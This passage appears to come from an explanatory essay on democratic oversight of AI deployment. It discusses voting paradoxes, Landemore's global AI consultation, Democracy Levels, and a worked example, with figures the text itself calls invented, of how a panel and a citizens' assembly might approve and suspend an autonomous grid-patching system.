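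The last design puts engineers and citizens on one panel. The citizens may simply follow the engineers on technical questions, and the engineers' votes count on questions of value, where they have no special skill. Even if everyone judges carefully, the result can depend on what they vote on. Suppose 11 members agree that a system deserves approval only if it is both safe enough and fair to the north:

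| Members | Safe enough? | Fair to the north? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 8 to 3 | Yes, 7 to 4 | No, 7 to 4 |

The panel approves the system if it votes on the two questions separately, but refuses if it votes on the request as a whole. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A chair who knew the members' views could get either result by choosing the procedure, so the organizers should set the procedure before the panel meets.

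### Landemore's three tiers and the global assembly

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a worldwide consultation on what AI should do and what it should never be allowed to do. It has three tiers, which work at different speeds:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to put the same questions to hundreds of millions of people. AI models summarize the answers in a draft within months, and show where regions disagree.
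2. People from around the world discuss the questions with one another online, with AI facilitators. They can correct or replace parts of the draft.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies over several years, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

If AI develops faster than expected, there is at least a draft. Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity, but notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. This defense is fair for a document meant to last, but weaker for approvals, because a one-year permission may expire long before anyone corrects the consultation behind it.

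The summaries could distort what people want. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She suggests having several models debate the draft and record their disagreements, though she concedes that a few companies would still control all of them. Those companies would also be asking the public about rules for their own products.

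The final text would be no more enforceable than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It might include a rule that no AI system may endanger hospitals. Governments and campaigners could cite that rule against a developer who ignored it, but they could not use it to determine whether the grid system endangers hospitals.

A month later, in the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, discussed why companies and countries do not slow down even when their leaders would like to. They compared these companies and countries to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but who can each leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal.

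Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two rivals, slowing down alone is worth 0, and racing is worth 6 whatever the other does. Each should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so. Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness every side trusts. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

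The assembly would therefore mainly build trust rather than improve forecasts, and it would still need technical evaluators to find out what the companies were doing. Its independence is also a weakness, because it could not compel anyone to open a data center to inspection or obey a limit. The argument also depends on the payoffs. If racing against a rival that slows down were worth 12 instead of 6, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and reassurance would not help.

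### How much power to hand over

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to describe such proposals. Their Democracy Levels measure how much power an authority that could decide alone, such as a company or regulator, has handed to a democratic process. Applied to rules for the grid system, the levels would work like this:

| Level | How the rules are made |
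|---|---|
| 0 | The authority writes them alone |
| 1 | The public gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| 2 | A public process writes them, and they take effect unless the authority uses a set procedure to amend or veto them |
| 3 | A public process writes them, and the authority cannot veto them |
| 4 | A set event, such as a new model, automatically starts a binding public process |
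| 5 | Public institutions also decide when and how such processes take place |

Different decisions can be at different levels. By these definitions, Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a publicly sourced constitution was at level 1. Landemore's consultation would also be at level 1 if companies could interpret its results as they liked.

The framework also covers the quality of the process, including whether participants are representative and informed, whether the authority can bind itself to the result, and whether the public trusts it. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up a level too soon can bind an organization to a poorly made decision.

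Because the levels are numbered, an organizer could still assume that a higher one is better for every question. A binding public vote may be sensible for deciding how much risk to accept, but using one to settle the fault rate could be a disaster. A high level also doesn't guarantee that the public will keep its power, since a company that gives an assembly the final say can usually take it back unless a law or contract prevents this.

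### The grid request from start to finish

Suppose the grid system has completed a winter pilot, and the developer asks permission for it to install changes across the whole grid for one year. The figures in this example are invented.

The organizers first separate the value questions from the factual ones. The north gains nothing from faster patches, so a citizens' assembly decides how much a northern person-day without power should count. Ana would count it once and Ben twice, and the members' median answer is 1.5. The legislature adopts that figure before anyone sees the final test results. Engineers answer the factual questions. They see two realistic possibilities, a sound system with a 0.1% chance of blacking out the north during the year and a flawed one with a 10% chance, and they think there is a 30% chance that this system is flawed.

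The organizers estimate competence by testing people on old cases whose outcomes those people do not know. Engineers are right 80% of the time, and assembly members 60% after a briefing. A sample of voters is right 51% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. The true figure could be below 50%, so the organizers rule out a referendum on the factual question. If judgments were independent, a majority of 11 engineers would be right 98.8% of the time and a majority of 101 assembly members 97.9%.

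But both bodies would rely on the developer's trials, which give misleading results 10% of the time. This lowers the panel's accuracy to 89.0% and the assembly's to 88.3%, so better evidence would help far more than choosing one body over the other. A team with diverse expertise can help find the misleading results. The organizers hire a security specialist, two relay engineers and two control-room operators to attack a separate test grid built with real relays. The team exposes 60% of the misleading results, which reduces their rate from 10% to 4%. The panel would then be right 94.9% of the time and the assembly 94.1%.

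Vetting shows that two of the 11 engineers have consulted only for this developer, so the organizers replace them. If those two had voted yes regardless of the evidence, a simple majority would have approved a flawed system 8.6% of the time even when the tests were sound, compared with 1.2% for an unbiased panel.

The threshold comes from the assembly's value judgment. Autonomy would prevent attacks that cause 80,000 person-days of harm a year. If the system is sound, the remaining risk to the north amounts to 7,500 weighted person-days (0.1% × 5 million × 1.5), for a net gain of 72,500. If the system is flawed, the risk amounts to 750,000, for a net loss of 670,000. Approval is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is below 9.8% (72,500 / (72,500 + 670,000)).

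A vote of six to five for approval would leave an 11% chance that the system is flawed, which is too high. A vote of seven to four would leave 2.4%, so the panel needs seven votes. If the assembly had agreed with Ana, the threshold would have been 15% and six votes would have been enough. The same method gives a quota of 53 for an assembly of 101.

The organizers can now compare the bodies by their average net gain per request, counting a refusal as zero:

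| Who judges whether the system is flawed | Approves a sound system | Approves a flawed system | Average gain in weighted person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 engineers, seven votes needed | 91.2% | 4.0% | 38,000 |
| 101 assembly members, 53 votes needed | 91.1% | 4.5% | 37,000 |
| 11 engineers who share a false theory, seven votes needed | 86.4% | 8.7% | 26,000 |

On the original assumptions, the engineers do slightly better. The last row changes one assumption by supposing that the engineers have all learned the same false theory of how AI systems fail, which misleads them in another 5% of cases. The assembly would then judge much better than the engineers. It would overtake them even if the theory misled them in only about another 0.5% of cases.

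This reversal requires the assembly to hear witnesses who reject the theory, since otherwise its members would probably adopt it too. It also requires an effective briefing. If members were right only 55% of the time, even the engineers with the false theory would do better. The organizers therefore ask each engineer separately, before the panel meets, how the system is most likely to fail. The answers differ, so they choose the panel and assign the questions as follows:

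| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| How much should the north's losses count, and which faults are serious? | Citizens' assembly, with the legislature's approval |
| How could the system fail? | The varied team of testers |
| Is the system flawed? | The 11 engineers, with seven votes needed to clear it |
| Should it get a one-year permission? | A minister who answers to the legislature and must publish reasons for departing from the panel's finding |
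| Did everyone keep to the agreed limits? | A new assembly, after ten months |

They do not give the first assembly a second vote on whether the system is flawed, because the assembly would rely on the same tests as the panel.

Finally, they decide what would end the permission early. The system makes 10,000 changes a year, and the law allows one serious fault per 10,000 changes. If the grid operator must suspend the system after the fourth serious fault in a year, a system exactly at the limit would lose its permission in 1.9% of years. A system with ten times as many faults would lose it in 99% of years, after about five months on average. Suspending after the second fault would stop the worse system in about ten weeks, but would also stop the acceptable one in 26% of years.

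The organizers decide that four panel votes can suspend the system. It is also suspended immediately if it causes a region-wide blackout, if the model is replaced, or if the number of engineers who can review changes by hand falls below 40. The operator can suspend the system without a vote, but needs seven panel votes to restart it.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

A sound design can deteriorate after a few years, and a clean safety record may not reveal this. The minister and the reviewing assembly should watch for these signs:

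- **The limits change after the test results arrive.** If officials redefine a serious fault in the month that the system exceeds the limit, the public no longer sets the limit.
- **Planted faults go unnoticed.** If testers who used to find nine out of ten now find five, a clean report means much less.
- **The panel's votes are nearly always unanimous.** The evidence may be clear, but the members may also have started to share a theory or talk only to one another.
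- **The evaluators see less each year.** They should report how much evidence the developer withheld and whether their conclusions depend on it.
- **The assembly only ever chooses between options that the developer or the engineers wrote.** Its members should be able to add an option and have someone test it.
- **Permissions get renewed because nobody can run the grid without the system.** If the operator keeps postponing its practice weeks without AI, the power to withdraw permission may exist only on paper.
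- **Nobody examines refusals.** The panel should keep testing some refused systems under supervision.
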